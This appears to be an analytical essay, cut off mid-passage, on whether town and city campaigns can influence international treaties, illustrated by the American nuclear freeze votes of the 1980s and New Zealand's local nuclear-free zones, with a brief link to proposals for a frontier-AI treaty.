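# Can Local and Municipal Campaigns Influence International Technology Treaties?

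## How treaties are made and where a city can act

Treaties are agreements between states, so a town cannot sign one. Town and city councils have nevertheless spent decades voting, legislating and lobbying on subjects that treaties govern, from nuclear weapons and landmines to greenhouse gases. People who want an international agreement on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) now have a practical reason to ask whether any of this changed what governments agreed to. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that on 23 September 2026 American lawmakers presented a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, while technology executives urged the United Nations to act. A day later Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute,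 a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN to rein in the AI race and asked for practical solutions. Most campaigners can get a hearing at a city council more easily than at a foreign ministry.

### From national position to binding text

Before a conference opens, ministers and officials in each government settle a national position, which sets out what their delegation will ask for and what it will accept. A council can write to them, and the letter has some weight where a minister or the local member of the legislature needs the town's votes. *Public pressure versus lobbying* (Rietig, 2011) lists early contact, before the government has fixed its position, among the factors that give a lobbyist influence. The study draws on 39 interviews, 51 survey responses, and observation of 85 meetings and events from the climate talks of 2009 to 2011. It covered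 environmental groups rather than mayors, so the finding applies to cities only by analogy.

Only states can negotiate a treaty. At UN climate conferences, everyone else attends as an observer, who can enter the corridors, the plenary sessions and some of the smaller working meetings but cannot vote. Lobbyists can hand delegates suggested wording, but they cannot enter the informal groups where the real bargaining happens, and Rietig rated their influence as usually low. Outsiders have more influence when a government includes them in its own delegation, and a mayor could join one if invited. They can also apply pressure through public protest and the press, which Rietig thought worked best when the protest was peaceful, the message clear, the coverage favorable and the crowd representative of a majority of voters.

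Signature comes next. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a head of state, head of government or foreign minister may sign a treaty, and anyone else needs written authorization from one of them. Only parties with treaty-making capacity can make a treaty, which means sovereign states and some international organizations. An agreement between mayors in different countries is therefore not a treaty, though it may be useful. UN officials once declined to register an instrument for an association of parliamentarians on similar grounds. Signature alone usually imposes no positive obligations on a state, but the state must in the meantime refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. At this stage, a city council can only urge its government to sign.

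Local campaigners have more opportunity to influence ratification, the step by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. There is generally no deadline, so the domestic debate can last for years. In the United States the president alone negotiates, but a treaty in the domestic sense then needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, Congressional Research Service). A little over a third of the senators can therefore stop a treaty, and all of them have constituents who sit on city councils. The Senate can also attach reservations, which the president must accept in order to ratify. However, presidents make most American commitments as executive agreements, which bind the country without the Senate's advice and consent, or as non-binding instruments. In those cases, a campaign that has lobbied senators has no treaty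 vote to influence.

Even a ratified treaty may not be in force. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court needed ratification by any sixty states, whereas the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty needs ratification by every state on a fixed list. A single ratification can decide whether a treaty takes effect under the second kind of rule but may make very little difference under the first, which affects how much a local campaign in any one country could hope to achieve.

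Many treaty provisions also need a national law before courts will enforce them. The legislature decides on that law, and a municipality can lobby for or against it like anyone else. A city may also have to carry out parts of the law, because building inspection, waste collection and zoning are often local jobs. A council can adopt a rule before the national law passes and show that it is workable.

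After that, the decisions return to states. Parties to the treaty propose and adopt amendments (adoption under the cluster munitions convention takes two-thirds of those present and voting), and in many treaties an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A municipality can contribute local experience of how the existing rule works, which its government may or may not raise in the negotiations. Treaty bodies also deal with states on compliance. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on ozone-destroying chemicals, provides for procedures against parties in breach, and the state is responsible even if the chemicals came from factories in a single city. Withdrawal is also a national decision, made under the treaty's own terms or, if it has none, under narrow conditions and with at least twelve months' notice. A city cannot stop its country from leaving, but it can still keep to the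 terms itself, as some American cities promised to do in 2017 when President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement.

### What a council can do

The easiest step for a city is to pass a resolution, a formal statement of the council's opinion that binds nobody. In the 1980s, Denver's council passed one asking Congress to give Central American refugees a temporary haven. *Animus of the Underling* (Leffel, 2018) takes this example from the municipal press of the period. Cities can also make a statement through street names. In 2021, a local mayor in Budapest renamed the streets around the site of a planned Chinese university, including one as Free Hong Kong Road.

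An ordinance is a local law that a municipality can enforce within its borders as far as higher law allows. A typical example is a zoning code that keeps factories out of a residential district. Under the rule of pre-emption, a valid law from a higher level of government overrides a conflicting local one.

Councils also control land, and some control harbors. They can refuse a building permit or impose a moratorium (a temporary halt) on all permits. *Cities and foreign policy* (Orjuela, 2026) describes how the Swedish port of Helsingborg decided to turn away ships that could not guarantee they carried no nuclear weapons, a decision overturned in 1990. Granting a permit can also have foreign consequences. Västerås, also in Sweden, treated a Russian Orthodox church near its airport as a routine building matter, and Russian intelligence was later suspected of using the church.

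A city has some economic influence through its purchasing and investment. Oslo will not buy from suppliers that help to maintain illegal occupations. Swedish municipalities have less freedom to do this. Several decided after 2022 to stop buying from Russian companies. Although this matched national government policy, courts ruled that political considerations may not guide municipal purchasing.

A mayor or city official can testify before a legislative committee, for example on what a new rail line would cost the city, and sometimes on foreign affairs. Finally, a municipality can join a city network, a standing organization of municipalities that acts across borders, such as Eurocities. Klaus (2023), in *How Mayors and City Leaders Are Reshaping Foreign Policy*, put the number of organized city associations at between 250 and 300, nearly half of them transnational. Members trade advice on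 issues like housing and transport. The larger networks also lobby. For example, they created and staffed the U20, a body through which cities address the G20 group of large economies.

### Telling influence from activity

Political scientists have mostly studied this problem in nongovernmental organizations. In *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, Betsill and Corell (2001) proposed that influence occurs when such an organization intentionally transmits information that alters negotiators' behavior. Their later wording, which Rietig adopts, adds that the behavior must differ "from what would have occurred otherwise". This introduces a counterfactual, which is what would probably have happened without the action. Betsill and Corell looked for changes in how negotiators framed an issue, what reached the agenda and what positions key states took, and they followed the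 messages from the organization to the delegates. This is a form of process tracing, in which the investigator spells out each step by which an action might have produced a result, then checks each step against the evidence. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group recommends this method for effects that are hard to quantify.

For towns the same reasoning yields four conditions. A claim of influence is credible when:

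1. the local action came before the decision;
2. the decision-makers' own records show that they responded to it;
3. the national position or the treaty text then changed;
4. rival explanations for the change are weaker.

The dates of a local campaign and a government decision are easy to check, but evidence that one influenced the other is harder to find. It is usually in minutes, letters and memoirs, and politicians have reasons both to flatter constituents and to deny that anyone pushed them. Where the files are closed, influence is unproven but not ruled out. Most claims of influence are hard to defend against rival explanations. The same public mood can draw people to a town meeting and sway a president, so the two events may happen close together although neither caused the other. A town may also change its own government's position without changing the treaty.

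Counting resolutions does not show how much influence they had. Andresen and Gulbrandsen complained that studies of environmental groups had often confused influence with access, activities or resources, and counting council votes invites the same mistake. Orjuela cites research that found Chicago's council has recently taken up foreign affairs more often, on subjects including Ukraine, Gaza and India, but this does not show whether anyone in Washington read its statements. A hundred towns may pass the same text because one organization mailed it to them, and a single resolution from a town that a wavering senator represents could matter more than all of theirs. The count is still useful as evidence of how much pressure was available, since Rietig argues that politicians take notice of a crowd that represents most voters.

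### The American movement of the 1980s

The richest source of examples is a wave of local activism in the United States that its supporters called municipal foreign policy. Leffel tells its history. In 1982 Michael Shuman, an attorney, founded the Center for Innovative Diplomacy in San Francisco to promote citizen diplomacy and local action against the arms race. The following year Larry Agran, the mayor of Irvine, California, started a network of local elected officials that grew to more than 250. The two organizations merged, moved to Irvine and published the *Bulletin of Municipal Foreign Policy*. Their members based their moral argument on the Nuremberg principle that a government's orders do not excuse a breach of international law. They also objected that the Reagan administration was cutting federal aid for local services while raising defense spending.

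The movement took up several causes. Over 100 American cities sold holdings in companies that did business in South Africa, and state and local measures together required the sale of almost $20 billion in stocks and bonds. Twenty-seven cities had declared themselves sanctuaries for Central American refugees by the end of 1987. Others declared themselves nuclear-free zones, closed to nuclear weapons, and by 1988 more than 3,800 localities in seventeen countries had done so.

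It is hard to tell how much the cities influenced these outcomes. When Salvadoran government forces kidnapped local officials in two towns, Baltimore and Berkeley pressed for their release through Congress and the US embassy, and the freed men credited the two cities. The order of events is consistent with their claim, but they were the beneficiaries, and Leffel's account includes no comparable statement from the people who had to be persuaded. The effect of divestment is even less clear. Leffel presents it as a response to federal sanctions of 1985 and 1986 that were too soft on corporations. Cities that divested for that reason cannot have caused those sanctions, although some councils had divested earlier. Apartheid ended in 1994 under pressure from many directions, above all from within South Africa. The evidence of influence is stronger for St. Paul, Minnesota, whose officials negotiated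 directly with the white-run city of George, which gave up an attempt to remove a black community of 1,800 people. But those negotiations were between two city governments, and no treaty was at stake.

This source calls for some caution because Leffel and Agran assembled the archive together, and its main evidence is the movement's own magazine. Leffel also writes that Nicaraguan voters removed a government Reagan supported in 1990, when they removed the Sandinistas, whom he had fought. The Center for Innovative Diplomacy lists among its principal accomplishments a computer network for peace activists, a book, the mobilization of thousands of local officials and the launch of an international environmental council. These are real achievements, but they are all things the movement built, not changes in a national government's decisions.

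Opponents took the nuclear-free cities movement seriously. Senator Jesse Helms called the cities "renegade local governments" and threatened to withhold transport money from those that divested. The legal scholar Peter Spiro objected more carefully that if every state could declare itself nuclear-free, the federal government might be unable to deploy nuclear weapons at all. Senator Daniel Moynihan took the other side, arguing that local moral positions had often spread until "policy rises from the grassroots of the nation to the nation's capital". Anyone claiming that a local campaign had influence has to show that this sequence occurred in that particular case.

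### Actors or lobbyists

Scholars call the foreign relations of cities and regions paradiplomacy. Perry World House (2025), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, defines the term as sub-state actors' capacity for foreign policy and their practice of it. Scholars disagree about how much independence the word implies, and Leffel thinks it implies a lot. He relies on world society theory, a sociological theory that norms such as human rights spread through international institutions and that local bodies will try to enforce them when a national government does not. Leffel (2022), in *Principles of Modern City Diplomacy*, extends the argument from the Cold War to the present. Official opinion has also moved toward seeing cities as more independent. Klaus notes that the US National Intelligence Council treated urbanization as a background trend in 2012, but by 2021 expected city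 governments to act on climate change and migration, "getting ahead of national governments in some cases".

Sceptics argue that cities depend on their national governments. Amiri and Kihlgren Grandi argue that thirty years of chasing trade and investment have compromised cities' ability to act separately from their states. National governments can also restrict cities directly. After Ekrem İmamoğlu, an opposition politician, won Istanbul in 2019, President Erdoğan curtailed the city's autonomy and cut off its state funding, and İmamoğlu sought money and allies abroad. In China, by Leffel's own account, city diplomacy is an extension of national policy. Even freer cities tend to participate as petitioners. Klaus, who is sympathetic to cities, describes mayors bringing "asks" for national governments to a 2023 summit in Denver, and local governments entered the UN climate talks in 1995 as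 observers.

Lawyers have also not settled whether cities have become subjects of international law, which the International Law Association (2022) posed as an open question. *The Urbanization of International Law and International Relations* argues that existing concepts cannot describe cities' changing status. *Cities as global actors*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), may offer the most useful description: cities belong to the hierarchy of the state but resemble nongovernmental organizations.

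While national governments are writing a treaty, a mayor is a lobbyist, perhaps one with better access than most. Once there is a treaty to carry out, the mayor has inspectors, a budget and some power to make law. A city's ban on a product changes what its residents can buy even if no diplomat hears of it, but the ban can change a treaty only if someone in a national government takes it up.

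## American town votes for a nuclear freeze, 1980 to 1987

In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, and three peace organizations published a four-page *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft built mainly to deliver them. Cuts would come later. According to Santese (2023) in *The SDI*, the reasoning was that each country could already destroy the other many times over, and that weapons designed to hit the other side's missiles would make war more likely. Forsberg also thought the two governments could verify a complete halt with the monitoring equipment they already had, and that this would be easier than verifying the complicated limits in existing agreements.

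Before December 1979, peace groups had been asking the United States alone to stop building nuclear weapons. That month, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Towns that voted for the freeze asked the US government to propose it to the Soviet Union. Unlike the nuclear-free zones of the same years, these votes prohibited nothing within a town's own borders.

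### Why the organizers started with towns

Randall Kehler, who worked at a community peace center in western Massachusetts, wanted a way to talk to his neighbors about something as abstract as the arms race. In the fall of 1979 he heard that Senator Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, had proposed a mutual halt as an amendment to SALT II, the arms treaty then before the Senate. In a later interview, WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, Kehler recalled realizing that he could explain this idea to a neighbor. Massachusetts lets citizens put advisory questions on the ballot if they collect enough signatures. Kehler found that canvassers could open conversations by telling people they would soon be voting on the arms race. He also expected the campaign to lose in Washington unless it first had support from all over the country.

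Forsberg's slower plan was for the campaign to win over the peace groups, then the big membership organizations, then the middle-class public, and only then enter electoral politics. Wittner writes that the movement's leaders were dismayed when western Massachusetts went to the ballot so early, although Kehler had begun organizing in January 1980, before Forsberg's *Call* came out.

The question appeared in three state senate districts in November 1980. It instructed each district's state senator to support a resolution asking the president to propose the moratorium to the Soviet Union, and asking Congress to move the money to civilian use. Wittner reports that it carried 59 of 62 towns, but the official returns in Massachusetts Election Statistics' *1980* show 57: 30 of 32 in the Berkshire district, 26 of 27 in the Franklin and Hampshire district, and one of three in the Hampden district,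 where Ludlow voted in favor and Springfield and Wilbraham narrowly against. The total vote was 95,079 to 65,643, which matches the 59 percent that Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* reported in 1982. Kehler remembered the margin as two to one.

Ronald Reagan, who had campaigned for a military buildup, won the presidency on the same day. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried. Kehler stayed on the phone until three in the morning offering this story to the national press, but almost nobody wanted it. *The Nation* printed it, and Jo and Nick Seidita read the article in California. They started organizing that December, and their campaign eventually put the freeze before the voters of Reagan's home state. The Massachusetts vote therefore had a traceable effect within weeks, but it was on other organizers.

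### From Vermont to ten states

A few Vermont towns and three in New Hampshire approved the freeze at their annual town meetings in 1981. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organization, then decided to campaign across Vermont. According to AFSC, its Vermont coordinator, David McCauley, modeled the campaign on the Massachusetts votes and added a protest walk from Washington to Moscow, two small places in Vermont. The walk got far more publicity because the federal government barred a Soviet embassy official from speaking at the end of it.

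Arnie Alpert, who worked for the organization in New Hampshire, described the method in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Arnie Alpert, 1987*, held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting. Ten registered voters could put an item on a town's agenda. While collecting their signatures, organizers learned who was sympathetic, who was hostile and who might do more than sign, so a town that voted on the freeze was likely to have a working peace group afterwards. Reporters asked Alpert why anyone in Washington or Moscow would care what voters in Peterborough or Rindge thought.

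Vermont towns voted on the freeze on 2 March 1982. The next morning, *129 Towns Back Freeze Of Weapons* (Tedford, 1982) reported 129 towns in favor, 18 against and six that had tabled the motion. Pittsfield backed it 43 to 2, while Franklin rejected it 113 to 11. Later totals are higher but differ slightly. Wittner gives 159 of 180 towns in favor, and Time's *In town meetings, citizens take a stand against nuclear arms* gives 161 of 192. In each count, more than four in five towns voted yes. Town meetings also debated the question. In Conway, New Hampshire, that same month, one man won applause by asking how many Russian towns would have the question on their agendas, according to the Mt. Ear Chronicles, and another won applause by replying that this was all the more reason to act.

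The press now took an interest, and on 10 March Senators Hatfield and Edward Kennedy presented a freeze resolution in the Senate. Kehler recalled talking to Kennedy by phone between the Vermont vote and that announcement. The timing suggests that the Vermont vote helped draw the senators in, but Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts had already introduced a House resolution in February.

That fall the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, where about a third of the national electorate lived. Voters approved it in nine of the states, in the District and in 34 of the 37 cities and counties. The campaign counted 11.6 million votes for the freeze and 7.9 million against. State results that a White House aide, Valis (1983), sent to a colleague the following January support the main points. Arizona voted no by 59 percent to 41, while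 California voted yes by only 52 to 48 and Massachusetts by nearly three to one. Afterwards the campaign asked for a meeting with Reagan. Its delegation included at least one Catholic bishop and, Kehler thought, the mayor of Detroit. Kehler told WGBH that the White House replied with a form letter thanking them for supporting the president.

By November 1983, according to Wittner, the freeze had endorsements from more than 370 city councils, 71 county councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures. These figures come from a leaflet the campaign itself published in 1984. Nobody seems to have checked them independently, but they are plausible because Time had already counted 31 city councils and 257 New England town meetings in the spring of 1982, when the campaign was only beginning to spread.

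### Two votes in the House

The resolution that reached Congress was milder than Forsberg's *Call*. It was nonbinding and asked the two countries to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze. On 5 August 1982 the House rejected it by 204 votes to 202. Santese cites a *Washington Post* report that the resolution's sponsors attributed its popularity in the House to the antinuclear groups, which had made it an election issue in many districts. The sponsors' account is better evidence of local influence than the number of endorsements, because it concerns what influenced the House members who voted.

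The first referendum may also have influenced a member of Congress. Most of the places that voted in 1980 were in the congressional district of Silvio Conte, a Republican. In January 1983 Conte joined Markey, a Democrat, in a letter promoting the new freeze resolution. Conte knew how his constituents had voted, though he may have favored the freeze anyway.

The House passed the resolution in early May 1983, by about two to one. The Senate rejected its own version that fall. Within weeks of the House vote, Congress also approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, and many of the same representatives voted for both. Kehler concluded that fewer than a hundred of the resolution's supporters in the House had ever wanted a freeze. The rest, he thought, had voted for it as an easy way to please their constituents. The local campaign had changed how representatives voted on a statement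 of opinion, but it had much less effect on how they voted on money for weapons.

### What the White House files contain

Until the end of 1981, the Reagan administration worried more about protesters in Europe than in the United States. Early in 1982, Kehler and Forsberg visited a State Department official who had apparently never heard of the freeze. He admitted that the European demonstrations were a little frightening but expected them to pass.

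A few months later the White House had set up an interdepartmental group to counter the freeze campaign. Santese calls it the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. William Clark, the national security adviser, led the effort behind it. His deputy, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner that he chaired the group and that its members came from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. McFarlane sent them around the country to speak against the freeze.

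Administration memos show that officials took the movement seriously, which is more direct evidence than claims of municipal influence usually have. In April 1982 Clark wrote that the freeze might be the administration's "most important national security opportunity and challenge". *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011) quotes a memo of 22 April in which Clark warned his colleagues against making enemies of Billy Graham, forty Catholic bishops "or the Mayor of Pella, Iowa". That month John Kwapisz, a lawyer, wrote to the White House that policy no longer depended only on Congress and that "the focus is shifting to local communities, to the grass roots".

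The same files are mostly about public relations. Red Cavaney, an official who dealt with outside groups, doubted that the White House could neutralize the movement and advised reducing its intensity instead. James Cicconi, an assistant to the chief of staff, argued that the administration had to adopt the language of a freeze to win over any freeze supporters. Others hoped to use abortion to divide Catholic bishops from the secular activists. Before Wisconsin voted in September 1982, Elizabeth Dole's office organized visiting speakers, newspaper articles, and calls and letters to the governor. Wisconsin approved the freeze anyway. Peterson found no sign that Reagan's advisers ever considered a freeze as a policy, and concludes that they treated it as a threat to the president's reelection.

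Reagan also attacked the movement in public, saying in November 1982 that foreign agents had helped to instigate it. Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee and whose district had taken part in the 1980 referendum, replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets directed the movement. An FBI report declassified in March 1983 supported Boland.

### Organized opposition in New Hampshire

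Local activists heard Reagan's charges repeated in their own town halls. Alpert knew of no organized opposition in New Hampshire in 1982. Then McCauley showed a film about the arms race at a church in New London, and several people in the audience objected that the Russians cheated and that America was behind. McCauley said the objectors had a lot in common and ought to get together. They founded the New Hampshire Association for Freedom through Strength, which brought in speakers and films much as the freeze groups had.

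The *Manchester Union Leader*, New Hampshire's large conservative daily, attacked the freeze every day leading up to the 1983 town meetings. Opponents could read aloud from the paper that the KGB was manipulating the campaign or that experts thought the Soviets would cheat, and most of their neighbors knew too little about missiles to answer. Alpert recalled that the freeze won only about half of its votes in New Hampshire that year. Support was also weaker in some Vermont towns. *Voters Still Interested in Peace, Disarmament* (The Burlington Free Press, 1983) reported that Cambridge voted the freeze down and that a point of order blocked it in Benson.

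The 1982 landslide was therefore partly due to the lack of an opponent. A congressman who read the Vermont result as settled opinion would have overestimated how firm the support was. The defeats led the New Hampshire activists to organize properly, with an elected committee and plans for the 1984 presidential primary.

### Did the freeze produce the treaties?

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. START, the first treaty to cut their long-range nuclear arsenals, followed in 1991. *How Vermont ended the Cold War, and other lessons in grassroots power*, an editorial in the local Vermont newspaper The Commons, gives the town meetings a considerable share of the credit. Wittner makes a more careful case for the influence of the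 movement as a whole. The strength of that case varies across Reagan's statements, his offers to the Soviets and the treaties the two countries signed.

The evidence that the freeze campaign influenced Reagan is strongest for his public statements. In October 1981 he talked about a nuclear war limited to Europe. On 17 April 1982, five weeks after the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution, he declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and told those who protested against it that he was with them. The memos urging him to sound like a peacemaker date from the same weeks. A president can change his language without changing his policy, but the timing and the memos both suggest that the freeze campaign prompted this change in language.

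The campaign's effect on Reagan's negotiating position is harder to judge. On 9 May 1982, at Eureka College in Illinois, he announced his opening proposal for START. Santese links the speech to the first meeting of the White House group, which wanted Reagan to show quickly that he shared the public's fears. Santese argues that Reagan was to some extent forced to make an offer before his buildup was complete. Congress and the NATO allies were also pressing him. But Reagan had announced START the previous fall, before most Americans had heard of the freeze, so the campaign probably influenced the timing of his proposal more than his decision to negotiate.

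It did not visibly soften the terms. Reagan proposed deep cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviets were ahead, and Maar cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis as saying that most observers thought the offer was designed to stall. Talks on both kinds of missile stopped at the end of 1983.

The central idea of the INF Treaty predates the Vermont vote. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles due to arrive in Western Europe if the Soviets removed theirs. This offer, known as the "zero option", was aimed at a European audience. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind it, expected the Soviets to refuse and wanted them to take the blame. Six years later the two countries signed a treaty built on that proposal. The biggest change in between was a Soviet leader's decision to accept it, and American town meetings had no say in that decision.

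Wittner argues that the disarmament movement won over Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985. Gorbachev met often with the movement's leaders, including some from the freeze campaign, halted Soviet nuclear tests unilaterally and said in 1988 that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organizations. If so, American activists influenced their own government's treaty by influencing the Soviet leader. But Gorbachev was then courting Western opinion, which gave him good reason to credit activists, and the groups he named were physicians, scientists, ecologists and peace organizations rather than towns. The cost of the arms race also gave him a separate reason to want a treaty.

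Reagan's own convictions are another rival explanation. In 1945, as a film actor, he belonged to a group that wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and several biographers treat his later diplomacy as the fulfillment of that wish. Peterson accepts that the wish was real, and notes that Reagan's diary for 12 June 1982, when up to a million people rallied for disarmament in New York, mentions a bad film but not the rally. But a belief held since 1945 cannot by itself explain why Reagan changed his tone in 1982. Wittner's best evidence connects the wish to public pressure. In the fall of 1983, Reagan told his secretary of state, George Shultz, that if arms control remained an issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Shultz recorded the remark in his memoirs. Public pressure seems to have given Reagan a reason to act on a wish he already had.

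European protest is hard to separate from American protest because both movements grew in the same years and opposed the same president. The zero option clearly owes more to Europe. But European protesters failed to stop the new missiles, which began to arrive in late 1983, and Peterson doubts that foreign demonstrations troubled Reagan much.

The strongest objection to Wittner is about timing. The freeze campaign peaked in 1982 and 1983. The Democrats adopted the freeze in their 1984 platform, and their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost 49 states. Gallup asked its last question about the freeze that September. When the INF negotiators finished in 1987, the campaign was merging with an older peace group. Peterson therefore criticizes Wittner for crediting the movement with policies of Reagan's second term, when it was too weak to influence them. The remark to Shultz suggests that earlier pressure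 can have late effects, but the freeze's link to these later policies is much weaker than its link to the speeches of 1982.

The pressure also helped produce the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the campaigners hated. Reagan announced this research program for a missile shield on 23 March 1983, a week after the House opened its second freeze debate, and presented it as a way to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him in 1982, partly as a reply to the freeze. Maar and Santese both think the speech took over the movement's language and much of its momentum. When Kehler saw a promotional film for the program in 1984, he thought at first that it was one of his own side's films. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Reagan's refusal to restrict the program was the main reason he and Gorbachev left without an agreement.

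Neither treaty was the mutual freeze that the towns had voted for. Reagan opposed a freeze throughout, and the two governments never negotiated one. By the early 1990s the two countries had stopped test explosions and cut their arsenals, but the United States was still deploying new submarine missiles. Wittner therefore overstates the change when he writes that both countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons by then.

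The treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed are no longer in force. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019, after accusing Russia of breaking it. START expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect in 2011. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the latest date its text allowed.

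## New Zealand's local nuclear-free zones and the national ban

Campaigners in New Zealand wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the country, which their government could do alone, whereas the American freeze needed two superpowers to agree. New Zealand neither owned nor hosted nuclear weapons, but it belonged to ANZUS, its 1951 defense treaty with Australia and the United States, and American warships called at its ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny whether a given ship carried nuclear weapons. In February 1985 the government refused to let one of these ships visit, and in June 1987 Parliament's ban became law. By that October, 105 local councils had declared their districts nuclear-free zones. The government had done for the whole country what the councils had done locally, but that alone does not show that the councils caused the national ban.

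### Winning over the councils

The campaign began in 1980, when George Armstrong and Andrew Beyer launched the Home Base Pacific Pilgrimage, which encouraged people to declare their homes, workplaces and churches free of nuclear weapons, put up a sticker and register with the organizers. According to the Disarmament and Security Centre's *Nuclear Free Zones Campaign*, an account by campaigners, the aim was to make New Zealand nuclear-free piece by piece. In *Flashback to NZ's nuclear-free law 1987*, a reprint of a 1986 article, Robie (2017) quotes the campaigner Maire Leadbeater, who recalled declaring dogs, cars and boats nuclear-free. She said it had seemed like small fry, but it gave activists a manageable goal and made elected councils take a stand.

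In January 1981 Larry Ross, an immigrant from Canada, founded the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone Committee in Christchurch, worked out a national strategy and organized the approach to councils. Devonport, the borough where the New Zealand navy is based, became the first council nuclear-free zone that March. *Nuclear war and the city* (Schregel, 2015), a comparison of municipal peace campaigns in four countries, traces the decision to a proposal from a local women's group. Christchurch and its port, Lyttelton, followed in March 1982, and Wellington, the capital, voted to do the same on 14 April (Te Papa, *April 1982*, 2012). Schregel recommends J. L. Stone's 2005 Massey University thesis as the comprehensive study of the New Zealand zones.

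The declarations had no legal force, whereas some American towns were passing ordinances with penalties. *A murmur of protest*, an editorial in the Christchurch newspaper The Press, treated the declarations as harmless and said that surely nobody expected the votes to make the government stop an ally from deploying nuclear weapons. In *Port to be N-free zone*, Lyttelton's mayor liked the principle but said it would have no effect on nuclear ships that came to the port. Both articles are in Papers Past, the National Library's newspaper archive.

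The council of Akaroa, a rural county near Christchurch, voted to become nuclear-weapons-free after first declining to do so. In February 1984, the Banks Peninsula Group for Nuclear Disarmament brought the council 300 signatures. The council declined to declare a zone but agreed to reconsider if the group could show what residents thought. According to Papers Past's *Akaroa votes to be nuclear-weapons-free*, eleven group members returned in April, having found 621 people in favor, 53 against and 177 who declined to sign either way.

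The chairman asked the group's leader, Mrs. G. Manhire, how she would feel if the Americans stopped making nuclear weapons and the Soviets did not. She said she would not like it but thought it unlikely. Another councillor warned that Antarctica might soon be a great source of minerals, that New Zealand was the closest base for reaching it, and that a zone would make the country look defenseless to foreign powers. Councillors J. Corboy and R. Grigg argued from the petition rather than from nuclear strategy. Corboy said elected members should take note of the majority whether they agreed with it or not, and Grigg added that the signatures came to about two-thirds of the county's adults. The motion passed by five votes to two, with one abstention.

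Nelson took longer to become a nuclear-free zone. When an American destroyer visited in October 1980, campaigners presented 700 signatures, but a committee voted to keep the matter from the full council. Seventy volunteers then went door to door. The Prow's *The Path to Nuclear Free Nelson*, a local history, reports that more than 60 percent of the people they approached signed, with little difference between richer and poorer areas. In August 1983 the campaigners returned with over 9,000 signatures, accompanied by a doctor, a former civil defense officer and the town's member of Parliament. The council approved the zone in September, with only one councillor voting against it. The campaigners then wrote to a parliamentary committee to ask for a national zone.

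Ross told Robie that he preferred councils to refuse at first, because campaigners then went door to door to talk to people. Auckland's councillors considered the question three times before they agreed. A committee in Riccarton, a Christchurch suburb, rejected a zone in 1982, and Papers Past's *Riccarton rejects nuclear zone move* quotes one member calling it "a lot of nonsense". Riccarton refused again the next year because it could not enforce a ban, although councillors agreed to object to nuclear arms in other ways, according to Papers Past's *N-free zone call fails*. The Auckland harbor board refused to receive a petition with more than 10,000 names, and its general manager called a nuclear-free harbor an empty gesture, as The Press reported in *No N-free zone on Auck. harbours* (1983).

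Several victories were narrow. Hamilton's sixteen councillors split evenly and the mayor cast the deciding vote, according to The Press' *Hamilton now 'N-free zone'* (1983). Heathcote County also needed its chairman's casting vote. The chairman doubted that the council had any jurisdiction over nuclear weapons and said, in Papers Past's *Heathcote County declares a nuclear-free zone*, "I don't think anyone is really going to take it very seriously."

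### Counting the zones

Heathcote became the 79th nuclear-free zone in late April 1984. The Disarmament and Security Centre counts 86 zones for that year, covering 61 percent of the population. Temocin (2021), in *From protest to politics*, puts coverage at over 66 percent by the July 1984 election. That figure probably belongs to 1986, and 61 percent is the better estimate for the election. Robie gave 66 percent in an article of September 1986. That December, The Press' *Increase in nuclear weapon-free zones* (1986) reported that Dunedin had just voted for a zone at the third attempt, bringing the total to 104. The vote raised coverage by 6 percentage points to 72 percent, so it had been 66 percent just before.

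By October 1987 there were 105 zones, still covering 72 percent of the population. About four-fifths of them had existed in 1984, so most of the local action came before the national ban. But the population percentages overstate support because they count every resident of a city like Hamilton, where half the councillors present had voted no.

### From a rebel vote to a refused ship

The Labour Party had opposed nuclear ships before any council did. Its government of 1972 to 1975, led at first by Norman Kirk, kept them out of New Zealand's ports. The conservative National Party then won power under Robert Muldoon and welcomed them back. Muldoon was still prime minister in 1984, with a one-seat majority.

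On 12 June 1984 Richard Prebble, a Labour member, introduced a bill to prohibit nuclear weapons and vessels, his third on the subject. Marilyn Waring, a National member, said she would cross the floor to vote for it. Herbert calculated in *Mr Prebble stonewalls bill* that if one independent member stayed away, the vote would be tied, and by custom the speaker would let a new bill pass its first reading. Prebble talked until time ran out because he wanted the government "to sweat it out a little longer".

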